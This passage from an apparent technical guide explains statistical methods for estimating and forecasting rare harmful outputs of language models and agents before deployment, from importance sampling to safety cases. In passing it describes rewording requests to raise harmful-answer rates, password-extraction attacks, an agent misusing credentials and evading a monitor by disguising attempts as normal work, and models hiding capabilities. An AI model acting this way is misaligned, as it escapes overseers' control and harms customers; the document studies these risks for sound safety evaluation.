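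The tester can limit how much the weights vary by keeping the two models similar. If a tenth of the answers come from the real model, and the tester calculates the weights for this mixture, no weight can exceed 10. Angell and colleagues describe mixing the models word by word, which ensures that no possible answer has zero probability but caps the weights less tightly as answers get longer. A more strongly modified model gives more harmful answers, but they resemble the real model's answers less, so the weights vary more. The researchers chose the modification by testing different versions on a tenth of the queries. For every model they tried, the chosen version gave more precise estimates than the alternatives.

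The weights can reveal a bad estimate. Over all answers, harmful and harmless, they average 1 in the long run. In the example, the 100 harmful answers have weights close to zero, so the other 400 should average about 1.25. If the grader wrongly flags one of those 400 as harmful, it adds about 1.25/500 to the estimate, which rises from 1 in 10,000 to 26 in 10,000, so about 96% of the new estimate comes from that one mistake.

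A common way to detect this is to calculate the effective number of harmful answers:

(Σw)² / Σw²

where both sums cover only the answers flagged as harmful. The result is 100 when 100 answers have equal weights, and drops to about 1.1 once the false flag is included. If the number is low, the tester should have someone read the answers with the largest weights, then draw more answers or use a milder modification. A high number doesn't prove that the estimate is right, because the sample may have missed the answers that would have had large weights. The tester should therefore also run plain sampling on some of the riskier queries and check that the two methods agree.

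### How much the wording matters

An accurate query risk applies only to one exact wording. Angell and colleagues had another language model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the StrongREJECT requests in 25 ways each. The rewording often changed the query risk by several orders of magnitude, even though they hadn't asked Grok-3 to make the requests more persuasive or to disguise them. The table shows the effect on a question about how best to spread xenophobic attitudes.

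| Model | Query risk, original wording | Query risk, riskiest rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | About 1 in 1.1 million | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | About 1 in 7.7 million | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 in 5,000 | 45% |

The smallest of these figures are uncertain because nobody could check them by plain sampling. Picking the highest of 25 estimates also tends to exaggerate the change, since random error will have inflated some of them. The researchers therefore drew 100 ordinary answers to each of 100 requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the requests in their original wording and to 61% in their riskiest rewording. For Phi-4 the share rose from 5% to 31%, and for Qwen from 17% to 64%.

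A tester who measures only one wording can therefore badly misjudge the risk of a request. Suppose users chose equally among 25 wordings, and Llama answered one harmfully 28% of the time and the others never. The average risk would be 1.1%, about 86,000 times the estimate for the original wording.

### From single queries to deployment

To turn query risks into a forecast for a whole deployment, the developer has to know how they vary among the queries users send. Let F(t) be the share of queries with a query risk of t or lower. If users send n queries independently, the probability that all of them stay at or below t is F(t)ⁿ. The probability that at least one exceeds t is therefore

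1 − F(t)ⁿ

Suppose that the developer considers a query dangerous if its query risk is above 10%, and that one query in 10,000 is dangerous. F(t) is then 0.9999, and the probability that 10,000 queries include at least one dangerous query is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. For 30,000 queries, the probability is 95%. At 1 million queries a day, the example model would receive about 100 dangerous queries a day and give harmful answers to at least 10 of them on average.

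A deployment can also produce harmful answers even if no single query is dangerous. If a million queries each have a query risk of one in a million, the chance of at least one harmful answer is again 63%. The developer should therefore estimate the average query risk as well as the highest.

To estimate the average query risk, it is better to ask many different questions than to ask a few repeatedly. Suppose one dose question in 10,000 has a query risk of 10% and the rest have none. The average is then 10 in a million, nearly four times the developer's limit. A random sample of 1,000 dose questions has about a 90% chance of including none of the dangerous ones, however precisely the developer estimates the risk of each question. Importance sampling reduces the uncertainty about the model's answers to each query, but not about which queries the model will receive.

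Angell and colleagues tested the formula on their 7,725 reworded requests. They used 30% of them to estimate F(t), and the result closely predicted how often the riskiest query in the other 70% would exceed various levels. This was a fairly easy test, because a random split usually puts some wordings of the same request in both parts. The estimate of F(t) can't extend beyond the riskiest query in the evaluation set. If none of 1,000 evaluation queries exceeds 10%, the estimated share above that level is zero, and the formula predicts that no future query will exceed it. Under the zero-failure bound, however, the share could be up to about one in 330, enough for thousands of dangerous queries a day.

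### Forecasting the riskiest query

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, deal with this by extrapolating from the riskiest evaluation queries. They first convert each query risk p into a score

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises with p and spreads out very small probabilities. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries with a score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maximums and minimums, shows that the highest values from many different distributions follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the logarithm of S falls along a straight line at high scores:

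ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set and extend the line. To find the score that one query in n exceeds, set S to 1/n and solve for ψ:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

Converting this score back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)) gives the forecast for the riskiest of n queries.

Suppose the fitted line puts the query risk that one query in 100 exceeds at one in a million, and the risk that one in 1,000 exceeds at one in 100,000. Then a is about −12.6 and b about −37.8. Each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln p by 5/6, which gives these forecasts:

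| Number of queries | Query risk of the riskiest one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 15,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 780 |

The developer can also use the line to find how often query risk will exceed a chosen level. In this example, about one query in 106 million has a query risk above 1%, so the model would receive one roughly every three and a half months.

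The forecast is sensitive to small errors in the line. If the second risk on the line had been 2 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, the forecast for a million queries would be 1 in 180 instead of 1 in 780.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries on each of 19 topics involving dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast how risky the worst query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. On average, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 50, compared with about 240 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The average error fell from a factor of roughly 100 when they used 100 queries to about 22 when they used 1,000. About 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, so some of the others must have missed by far more. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the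 time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

Most of these tests measured the probability that the model would produce one specific sentence containing dangerous information, which a computer can calculate without generating any answers. This measure misses answers that give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment closer to real use, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked whether they contained a key term. The forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5. But 100 answers can't measure a query's risk if it is far below 1%, so this result doesn't show that the method is equally accurate for rarer harms.

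None of the deployments in these tests was more than 1,000 times as large as the evaluation set. Jones and colleagues argue that forecasts for billions of queries require only slightly more extrapolation, but they did not test this.

### Why the forecast can be too low

According to *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), the forecast assumes that the relation between score and rarity follows a straight line well beyond the evaluation data, and that the evaluation set includes the kinds of query that will be riskiest in deployment.

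The second assumption often fails because the most dangerous kind of query may be rare. In one of the paper's experiments, attackers tried to make a model reveal a password, and 0.32% of the attempts were of an especially effective type. An evaluation set of 44 attempts would usually contain none of these, while a deployment of 891 would usually contain at least one. The line would then be fitted only to the weaker attempts, so extending it could not account for the stronger ones.

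The forecast also failed on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of conversations with real users, and measured the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models they tested. In one example, which they chose for its large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60.

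This is a more serious problem for a developer than the average errors that Jones and colleagues reported, because their method overestimated more often than it underestimated. The difference may arise because they generated all the queries on a topic from the same instructions, which probably made the queries more alike than prompts from thousands of different users. A developer should therefore test the forecast on its own traffic before relying on it, by using a small part of last month's queries to predict how risky the riskiest of the rest are.

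Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model to make the forecast more accurate. In the password experiment, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks far less likely. A version designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the squared error on the toxic prompts by a factor of about three. But this kind of training is risky, because without the method's safeguards, it improved the forecast while raising the highest leak probability from about 11% to over 50%. A developer that uses this technique should check the trained model with measurements not used in its training.

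### Harms rarer than one in 100,000

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) began research on this problem in language models, although others had studied it earlier for image recognition. Wu and Hilton reversed the setup used by Angell and colleagues by having their models always choose the most probable word, so all the randomness came from the input. For each of eight kinds of random text, they asked how often a particular word would be the model's next word.

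The true probabilities of the target word ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Wu and Hilton found them by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs, then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs. Plain sampling would rarely produce the target word in that many runs.

Wu and Hilton tested two forms of importance sampling, which both searched for inputs likely to produce the word. They also tested two methods that don't need to find such an input. The better one recorded the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and split each record into two parts. It then recombined parts from different inputs as if they were independent, which turned 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Importance sampling gave the best estimates, but Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods that don't rely on a search, because a search can fail. For example, importance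 sampling would give an estimate of zero if testers couldn't find a backdoor's trigger phrase.

Estimates of zero were common for the rarest words. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that Wu and Hilton adjusted these estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. A developer would not know those probabilities. Parulekar and Liu instead use multilevel splitting, which breaks one very rare event into a series of more common ones. If a model's internal activity has to pass nine thresholds in turn to produce the word, and one case in ten passes each threshold after passing the one before, the overall probability is one in a billion. At each stage the software keeps the cases that passed, makes varied copies of them and continues from those, so it never has to wait for a one-in-a-billion event.

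Multilevel splitting generally did better than recombination when Parulekar and Liu penalized overestimates and underestimates equally. When they penalized underestimates much more heavily, recombination did better because it tended to overestimate. If wrongly passing a model would do far more harm than wrongly stopping it, a developer may reasonably prefer recombination, even though it is less accurate overall.

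Both studies used single-word outputs and models with one, two or four layers, far smaller than any commercial chatbot. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to sample rare full-length answers, but according to Angell and colleagues, it was tested on the readability of text from a model trained on simple stories. Angell and colleagues come closest to what a developer needs, because they estimate the probability of complete harmful answers from models that people use.

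### Using the estimates at a gate

A high estimate of query risk is strong evidence against a model, because people can read the harmful answers behind it and check the weights. A low estimate is weaker evidence of safety, because the search or the grader may have missed harmful answers.

The developer has the weights it needs to modify the model and calculate probabilities, but an outside tester who can only send queries has to rely on plain repeated sampling. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately causing many severe failures can be dangerous even in a test, so the developer should keep the modified model isolated and must not connect it to real tools.

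Angell and colleagues tested only single answers from models that don't reason at length before answering. In a conversation, the tester would have to simulate the user's replies and multiply the weights from every turn. Weights that differ by a factor of three on each turn could differ by a factor of about 59,000 after ten turns, so a few conversations would dominate the estimate. The same problem would affect agents that carry out long tasks.

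Both ways of forecasting the riskiest query also assume that future queries will resemble the evaluation set. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew the evaluation attempts in the password experiment only from the mildest type and the later attempts from the other types, the squared forecast error more than quadrupled. Jones and colleagues suggest taking evaluation queries from past use or a small trial launch, but note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

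In the running example, the developer should still base its decision about dangerous doses mainly on the 1.1 million clean answers to different questions. It can use the newer methods to look for questions that would break the limit. For instance, it could estimate the query risk of 1,000 dose questions, reword the riskiest ones, and forecast the highest query risk among the 365,000 dose questions it expects in a year. Forecasts from 1,000 evaluation queries are off by a factor of 22 on average, so if a forecast of one in 10,000 is too low by that much, the true query risk is about one in 450. That risk would hardly matter if one person asked the question once, but if the wording spread online and 10,000 people copied it, about 22 of them would receive a dangerous dose. The developer should therefore repeat the forecast on live queries and watch for wordings that suddenly become popular.

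## When a few extreme events carry most of the harm

The methods so far count all harmful answers equally. But one wrong answer may waste an afternoon while another kills somebody, so two models with equal harm rates can cause very different amounts of harm. Expected harm is the expected number of harmful events multiplied by their average severity, so a developer has to estimate both. Average severity is harder to estimate than the number of events when severity has a heavy tail, meaning that rare, extreme events cause much of the total harm.

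### How often and how bad

Suppose the developer in the running example also offers its model as an agent that can edit files and spend money for customers. Each harmful event costs at least $1,000, and the costs follow a Pareto distribution, a standard model of heavy tails. The probability that an event costs more than x dollars is

(1,000 / x)^α

where α (alpha) is the tail index. A lower index means a heavier tail. With an illustrative index of 1.1, half of all events cost less than about $1,900, but the average cost is $11,000.

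The worst fraction q of events accounts for a share q^(1 − 1/α) of the expected harm. With an index α of 1.1, the worst one in 1,000 events cost more than $534,000 each and account for about 53% of the expected harm. A record of 1,000 events has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of including none of them. In that case, the recorded costs average about $5,100, less than half the true figure, and no one can detect the error from the data.

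| Tail index | Average cost of an event | Share of expected harm from the worst 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2,000 | 3% |
| 1.5 | $3,000 | 10% |
| 1.2 | $6,000 | 32% |
| 1.1 | $11,000 | 53% |
| 1.05 | $21,000 | 72% |

A model with an index of 1.1 does about 1.4 times as much expected harm as a model with an index of 2, even if it causes only a quarter as many harmful events. A developer that compared only how often the models cause harm would choose the worse one. Comparing the median cost of an event wouldn't help much, because it is about $1,900 for the first model and $1,400 for the second.

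Real losses have some upper limit, which a Pareto distribution lacks. But even if no event can cost more than $1 billion, the average loss is still about $8,500, and the worst one in 1,000 events account for about 40% of the expected harm.

### Fitting the tail above a threshold

To estimate the chance of an event larger than any on record, statisticians use extreme value theory, which Angell and colleagues also draw on to forecast the riskiest query. The usual method, peaks over threshold, ignores ordinary events and fits a curve only to those above a high threshold. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, explains that under broad conditions the excess above a high threshold approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

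P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ (sigma) sets the scale and ξ (xi) the shape. A positive shape means a heavy tail, zero means the probability falls exponentially, and a negative shape means a hard upper limit. The Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1.1 has a shape of 1/1.1, or 0.91.

Suppose that 100 of 2,000 recorded events cost more than a threshold of $20,000, and that the best fit has a scale of $20,000 and a shape ξ of 0.5. The standard error of the shape is about (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of events above the threshold. Here it is 0.15, so the 95% interval for the shape runs from about 0.21 to 0.79. The table shows how often an event would exceed a given cost at each end of that interval, keeping the scale fixed for simplicity.

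| Cost of the event | Shape 0.21 | Shape 0.5 | Shape 0.79 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $100,000 | 1 in 365 | 1 in 180 | 1 in 120 |
| Over $1 million | 1 in 2.1 million | 1 in 13,000 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Over $10 million | 1 in 87 billion | 1 in 1.3 million | 1 in 39,000 |

The two ends of the interval differ by a factor of three at $100,000 and by a factor of about 2 million at $10 million. The fit is least certain for the most expensive events because there is almost no data on them. Lowering the threshold brings in more events, but the curve may not describe those smaller events well.

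Zhou tried the method on four open language models. Each completed 30,000 prompts from a collection for testing toxicity, and a classifier scored the completions from 0 to 1. In an earlier pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise the shape parameter of its tail from 0.69 to 0.97. But only 100 scores in each condition were above the threshold, and with 30,000 prompts the difference shrank from 0.28 to 0.009. A standard test of the curve's fit had not detected a problem in the pilot data.

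The shape estimates from the full data, between 0.91 and 1.21, were also wrong. They suggested tails as heavy as the Pareto example's because the classifier's scores cannot exceed 1 and the most toxic completions had piled up just below that limit. When Zhou converted the scores to a scale without an upper limit, the heavy tails disappeared. Two of the models still seemed to differ at one of five thresholds, but not at its neighbours, so a developer should report the shape over a range of thresholds. Zhou calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 in shape takes at least 1,570 scores above the threshold for each model, or about 31,400 prompts if the threshold is the 95th percentile.

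Zhou used only one collection of prompts, and only two of the models were similar enough in other respects for a fair comparison. The classifier's scores are also a weak measure of harm, since it gave nearly identical scores to a fictional threat of violence, a sports fan's rant and a quoted argument. A developer that wants to know how bad the worst events are should measure severity in injuries or money, even if that leaves far fewer data points.

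*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that searching for a model's worst answers produces severe examples but not their probability. The paper's method, RARETRAP, finds severe examples and estimates their probability under a chosen distribution of prompts. The developer must still show that its users' prompts resemble that distribution.

### Kinds of failure nobody has seen

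A fitted tail describes only the kinds of harm the developer has recorded. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, gives the probability that the next trial will show a new kind. It is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of trials. If 6 kinds of harm each appeared once in 2,000 trials, the estimate is 0.3%.

The reasoning is that any of the 2,000 trials could have come last. The last trial would have revealed a new kind of failure only if that kind appeared in no other trial, which is true of 6 of the 2,000, or 0.3%. At 1 million queries a day, that is about 3,000 failures a day of kinds that testing never revealed.

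The estimate assumes that the trials are independent and come from the same distribution as future use. It also depends on how the developer sorts failures into kinds. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that grouping text by its wording puts paraphrases in separate groups, which inflates the number of kinds seen once. A developer that counts deleting a database and deleting its backup as different kinds will get a higher estimate than one that calls both "data loss". The developer should therefore write the sorting rule before the test.

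Chance can also make the estimate badly wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee that holds for any distribution, but with 2,000 trials and 95% confidence, its margin of error is about 11 percentage points, far larger than the estimate of 0.3%. The developer can get a tighter limit by freezing its list of known kinds and then running new trials. If 3,000 new trials show nothing outside the list, the zero-failure bound puts the probability of an unlisted kind below one in 1,000.

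Developers usually prefer to keep testing until new kinds stop appearing, so they need a limit on the probability of a new kind that accounts for repeated checks. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) provides one. Like the sequential test described earlier, the method keeps a running score, here for the claim that this probability is below some level. The score rises a little after each trial without a new kind and falls sharply after each trial with one.

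The method works because this probability can only fall as the list of known kinds grows, so an upper limit on its past value also holds for the future. Early trials reveal many new kinds and would drive the score close to zero, so Li and colleagues average many scores that start at different trials.

The method was tested on 4,961 recorded sessions of people working with coding agents, in which a language model had identified 538 kinds of failure. It needed 3,045 sessions on average to show that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10%. When a cheap automatic grader did most of the labelling, the number of careful labels dropped to 896, but the number of sessions rose to 8,943. A 10% chance of an unfamiliar failure in the next session is a weak assurance, though the chance would have been lower with broader categories.

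*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good-Turing idea from situations that tests missed entirely to include those they covered too thinly. Neither approach accounts for severity. Li and colleagues acknowledge that sampling can't put an upper limit on the expected harm from unseen failures if an event too rare to detect could do unlimited harm.

### Why testing alone cannot show extreme reliability

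Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago, when computers began to control flight. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years to see a failure.

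Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, calculate what a clean test says about the future. If an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees t hours without a failure, the probability of another s hours without one is

t / (t + s)

After t clean hours, a system therefore has only an even chance of another t clean hours. Likewise, after a million clean answers, the example developer would have a 50% chance that the next million, which is one day of use, would also be clean. For a 99% chance, it would need 99 million clean answers.

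Repairing faults as they appear helps less and less, because common faults appear first and the remaining ones are rarer. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, testing for 12 times as long made the average time between failures only 3.6 times as long. In data from some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A repair may also introduce a new fault, which tests run before the repair could not have detected.

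Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. If a system gets one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, the 1.1 million years of testing become 16 days. Language models partly fit this exception, because a developer can run many copies at once. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that cheap computing has made much longer tests feasible. They add that they never proposed a fixed numerical limit. They argue that the main doubt then shifts to the test equipment and the program that judges the results, which for a language model are the simulation and the grader.

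### Adding what the developer already knows

The main reply to this argument is that people can start from what they already know. A developer may know that it built the model with a careful method, that similar models have worked safely and that the training data lacked certain material. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with test results.

Littlewood and Strigini agree in principle but expect only a modest gain. If n earlier products of the same method all succeeded, and we have no other information, the probability that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 92%, which is far below the confidence needed when failure could be catastrophic. The formula also applies only if the new product resembles the old ones, and engineers have no accepted measure of similarity for software. The resemblance is especially doubtful for a new AI model that can do things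 its predecessors could not.

In 2011 they put more weight on the probability of perfection, the chance that a system has no fault of the relevant kind. Good engineering practice is evidence of perfection rather than of any particular failure rate. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that its model lacks a certain fault, and thinks the fault would cause harm once in 100,000 queries if present. After 300,000 tests with no harm, the probability that the fault exists drops from 10% to about 0.6%. Averaged over both possibilities, the harm rate is about one in 18 million queries. The tests alone would have excluded only rates above one in 100,000.

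If the fault would cause harm only once in 10 million queries, the same tests leave its probability almost unchanged, at 9.7%. If the developer had no good grounds for its initial 90%, the result of one in 18 million is also unfounded. It is also hard to claim that a language model is perfect, because it assigns some probability to almost any text.

### Breaking a catastrophe into stages

A catastrophe usually requires several failures in sequence, and each may happen often enough to measure. In the running example, the agent might try to use a password it was not given, a monitor might fail to stop it, and the agent might then reach other customers' systems before staff shut it down. The probability of the whole sequence is the product of three probabilities: that the agent tries, that the monitor fails to stop an attempt, and that the agent reaches other customers' systems once the monitor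 has failed.

Suppose the developer runs 300 trials of each of the three stages and sees no failures. For the upper limits on all three failure rates to hold together with 95% confidence, each must hold with about 98.3% confidence, which puts each limit at about 1.36%. The product of the three limits is about 2.5 in a million. To show a rate this low directly, the developer would need about 1.2 million tests of the whole system without a failure, instead of 900 shorter tests.

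The calculation doesn't assume that the stages fail independently, but every trial must begin from a state in which the previous stage has already failed. This requirement is a weakness because if the agent never misused a password in the first 300 trials, the developer has to invent attempts to test the monitor. The monitor may catch every invented attempt but miss half of the agent's real ones, perhaps because the agent makes them only when they look like normal work. The true limit would then be about 37 times higher.

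The developer can take more realistic starting states from incidents with earlier models, or from a version of the model modified to misbehave more often. The multilevel splitting described earlier avoids the problem by continuing only from cases that passed the previous stage, but it needs some such cases to start from. The product also covers only one route to the catastrophe. An agent that destroys data with its own valid password passes through none of these stages, so the developer has to estimate a limit for each important route and add the limits up.

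At 1 million tasks a day, a limit of 2.5 in a million would still allow up to 2.5 catastrophes a day. With 10,000 clean trials at each stage, the limit drops to about 7 in 100 billion, or one catastrophe in 40 years. Establishing the same limit by direct testing would take about 44 billion trials. When the limit is this low, the estimate is much more likely to be wrong because of an unrealistic starting state or an overlooked route to catastrophe than because of chance, and running more trials would not fix either of those problems.

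### Showing that a capability is absent

Evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability can rule out the worst events without any estimate of their rate, because the model would fail however often it tried.

To check that failed attempts don't simply reflect weak testing, Kaur proposes a positive control, meaning a reference model known to have the capability. The testers first measure how often their procedure succeeds on that model. Let q₁ be the probability that one complete attempt by an expert team succeeds against a dangerous model, and q₀ the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. A failed attempt then multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by

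(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

If the procedure succeeds against 90% of dangerous models (q₁) and 10% of acceptable ones (q₀), one failed attempt cuts the odds that a model is dangerous by a factor of nine. A fixed list of questions would need about 4,400 harmless answers to cut the odds as much, if a dangerous model answered one question in 1,000 harmfully and an acceptable model one in 2,000. If q₀ were 85% instead, even five failed attempts would cut the odds by less than a factor of nine.

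Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never publish the success rate. The rate is also uncertain: if the testers succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts on the reference model, q₁ could be as low as 61%, and one failed attempt would cut the odds only by a factor of 2.3. The control also loses much of its value if the tested model hides what it can do and the reference model doesn't.

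### Limiting what a failure can reach

A developer can also limit the largest losses by restricting what the model can access. Suppose it limits the agent's spending and permissions so that no event can cost more than $100,000. With a tail index of 1.1, the limit affects only about one event in 160, but it reduces the average cost from $11,000 to $4,700, which lowers expected losses more than preventing half of all harmful events would.

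The limit also makes it possible to estimate the average remaining harm to within about 14% from 1,000 recorded events. Without the limit, the variance of the harm is infinite, so the usual margin of error for an average doesn't exist. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler recommend this approach for aircraft computers, advising engineers to design a system so that its reliability doesn't depend directly on quantities they cannot measure accurately.

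Something simpler than the model should enforce the limit, such as a payment system that rejects large transfers whatever the agent writes. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes how to calculate the risk of a suitably designed system with simple arithmetic. Suppose the agent attempts a forbidden transfer in one task in 10,000, and the developer is 99% sure that the payment system's rule has no fault. The probability that a given task leads to a forbidden transfer is then at most one in a million.

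That figure combines a frequency with a degree of belief. If the rule has a fault, the agent may keep making a forbidden transfer in one of every 10,000 tasks until somebody notices. A developer that uses the same rule for all its customers exposes them all to the same 1% chance that it is faulty.

Limits of this kind suit agents better than chatbots. A spending limit can't prevent the harm from an answer that teaches someone to make a weapon, because that harm happens outside the conversation. A developer also can't enforce limits on published weights. And limits work only if they exist in practice. The restrictions in AISI's earlier test did not, and agents with open internet access acted against real people and organisations.

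### Releasing on evidence about the process

Makers of sterile medicines face a similar problem, because even one contaminated vial can kill a patient. If 1% of the vials in a batch are contaminated, a test of 20 vials will find none of them 82% of the time. The usual target is no more than one contaminated vial in a million, and showing that directly would require testing about 3 million vials and finding them all clean. Manufacturers therefore rely mainly on controlling the sterilisation, and regulators let some of them release batches based on records of heat and time, without testing the finished product.

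Suppose every two minutes of heat kills 90% of the bacterial spores still alive in a vial. A vial that starts with 1,000 spores has an average of one left after 6 minutes, and about a one in a million chance of containing any after 18. Scientists can estimate that chance without observing such a rare event, because they measure the death rate while there are still many spores to count. They use instruments to confirm that each batch received enough heat.

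AI developers have no comparable law linking measurements made during training to the rate of catastrophic harm, and other software engineers lack one too. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that omits guidance on predicting reliability from development records because the available methods did not give trustworthy results. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that engineers still disagreed about what following a widely used safety standard proves about the finished product.

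Pan, Hong and Xie's *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts engineering methods that could supply some of this evidence. These include precise definitions of failure, a stated range of operating conditions, a systematic review of how each part could fail, and monitoring during use. Pan and colleagues consider these principles a usable foundation but call for new measurements and safeguards because AI systems change so quickly.

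Process evidence is most useful when the process itself prevents the harm. If the developer in the running example could show that a set of documents came from a trusted archive, and that their hashes have not changed since before any attacker had access, it would have good reason to accept them without the huge random sample otherwise needed to detect planted documents. The claim would depend on the archive's security and on complete records. No such records exist for documents from the open web, where anyone can publish a page.

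A drug manufacturer that changes its steriliser has to validate the process again before relying on the records. Developers often change the data, the training method and the model's design at once, so one model's safety record may be weak evidence about the process that produced the next. A developer that wants to rely on evidence about its process should change fewer things at a time and record which process produced which failures.

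## Making, recording and revisiting the decision

When a developer has to decide, it may have a sample of documents, a search of the batch, a trial model, a million graded answers and a report from outside testers. These results concern different hazards, and some are much stronger evidence than others. Someone has to make one decision from them and record it so that others can check it and reopen it later.

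### From separate results to one decision

The developer can accept the batch or model, accept it with restrictions on its use, repair and retest it, or reject it. The simplest sound rule is that each hazard must stay within its own limit, because an average score would let a low rate of abusive text offset a planted backdoor.

Under this rule, the chance of wrongly stopping a good model grows with the number of tests. If a good model has a 5% chance of failing each of five independent tests, it has a 23% chance of failing at least one. The chance of wrongly passing a bad model doesn't grow in the same way, because a model that breaks one limit still has to pass the test for that limit. A developer with many criteria should therefore use larger samples, so that each test stops good models less often, and should not excuse one failure because the other results look good.

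For the running example, the results and decisions might look like this. The last row belongs to a later gate, after training.

| Hazard | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive text | One abusive document in a random sample of 6,295 | Accept |
| Working passwords | The scanner catches 99.9%, so about ten of 10,000 probably remain | Train on the batch but do not publish it |
| Planted backdoor | The search found nothing, but anyone could post on the forum that supplied 100,000 documents | Reject the forum's documents and keep the rest |
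| Political slant | A shift of 1.5 points, with a margin of error of 1.2 | Repair and retest |
| Dangerous doses | None in 1.25 million answers, with a grader that catches at least 90% | Accept for up to 1 million queries a day |

When several results concern the same hazard, the developer can multiply their likelihood ratios, but only if the tests are independent. Suppose a bad batch passes each of two independent tests 5% of the time and a good batch always passes. A bad batch passes both one time in 400, so the combined likelihood ratio is 0.0025. In the running example, training required a ratio of at most 0.08 and publication a ratio of at most 0.004, so passing both tests would justify both.

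But suppose the same grader marked both tests, and there is a 5% chance that it cannot recognise this kind of harm at all. A bad batch then passes both tests about 5.2% of the time, which is low enough to justify training on the batch but not publishing it. More tests with the same grader can never bring that figure below 5%, so the developer should instead add a test that would fail for different reasons. Kaur suggests that a safety case would be unsound if it claimed more confidence than its combined evidence supports, but doubts whether this idea will work for real cases that mix numbers with qualitative arguments.

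Accepting with limits often means having people review part of the work. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much review different models need. Agents answered questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan, and an oversight rule decided which answers went to a clinician. Without review, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 was right 72.5% of the time. To reach a target of 76%, clinicians had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. The target is low for medical work, but the results show that models with nearly equal accuracy can need different amounts of review.

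The cost of human review can determine whether a developer relies on it or repairs the agent instead. Suppose an agent makes harmful transfers in 100 of every million tasks, and the limit is 10. If the riskiest 5% of tasks contain 95% of the harmful transfers, and people review those tasks and stop 96% of the harmful transfers in them, about 8.8 per million tasks remain, just under the limit. At 1 million tasks a day and two minutes per review, this takes more than 200 full-time reviewers. Repairing the agent may be cheaper.

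### What a safety case adds to a checklist

A safety case is an argument that a model is safe. The developer breaks that claim into smaller ones until there is evidence for each, and explains why the evidence is enough. A completed checklist shows that the developer ran each test, but not that the results together are enough to conclude the model is safe.

In the running example, the main claim is that the model will give no more than one dangerous dose a year. It depends on several smaller claims: that the test questions resemble the ones users ask, that the grader recognises dangerous doses, that the released model is the one that was tested, and that use stays below 1 million queries a day. If all the test questions were in English and a third of users wrote in Spanish, the developer could still tick "dose test" on a checklist. But a reader of the safety case would look for evidence that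 the test questions resemble users' questions and find none for Spanish.

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan's *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). They argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name but left out much of the method. In other industries, engineers start the safety case when development starts and maintain it until the system is retired. AI safety cases are mostly made at deployment, on the grounds that tests found nothing wrong with the model. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout the design, not because test planes don't crash. For AI, such decisions include changing the training data to limit knowledge of weapons, or considering, before building a new kind of model, whether its reasoning would be harder to read.

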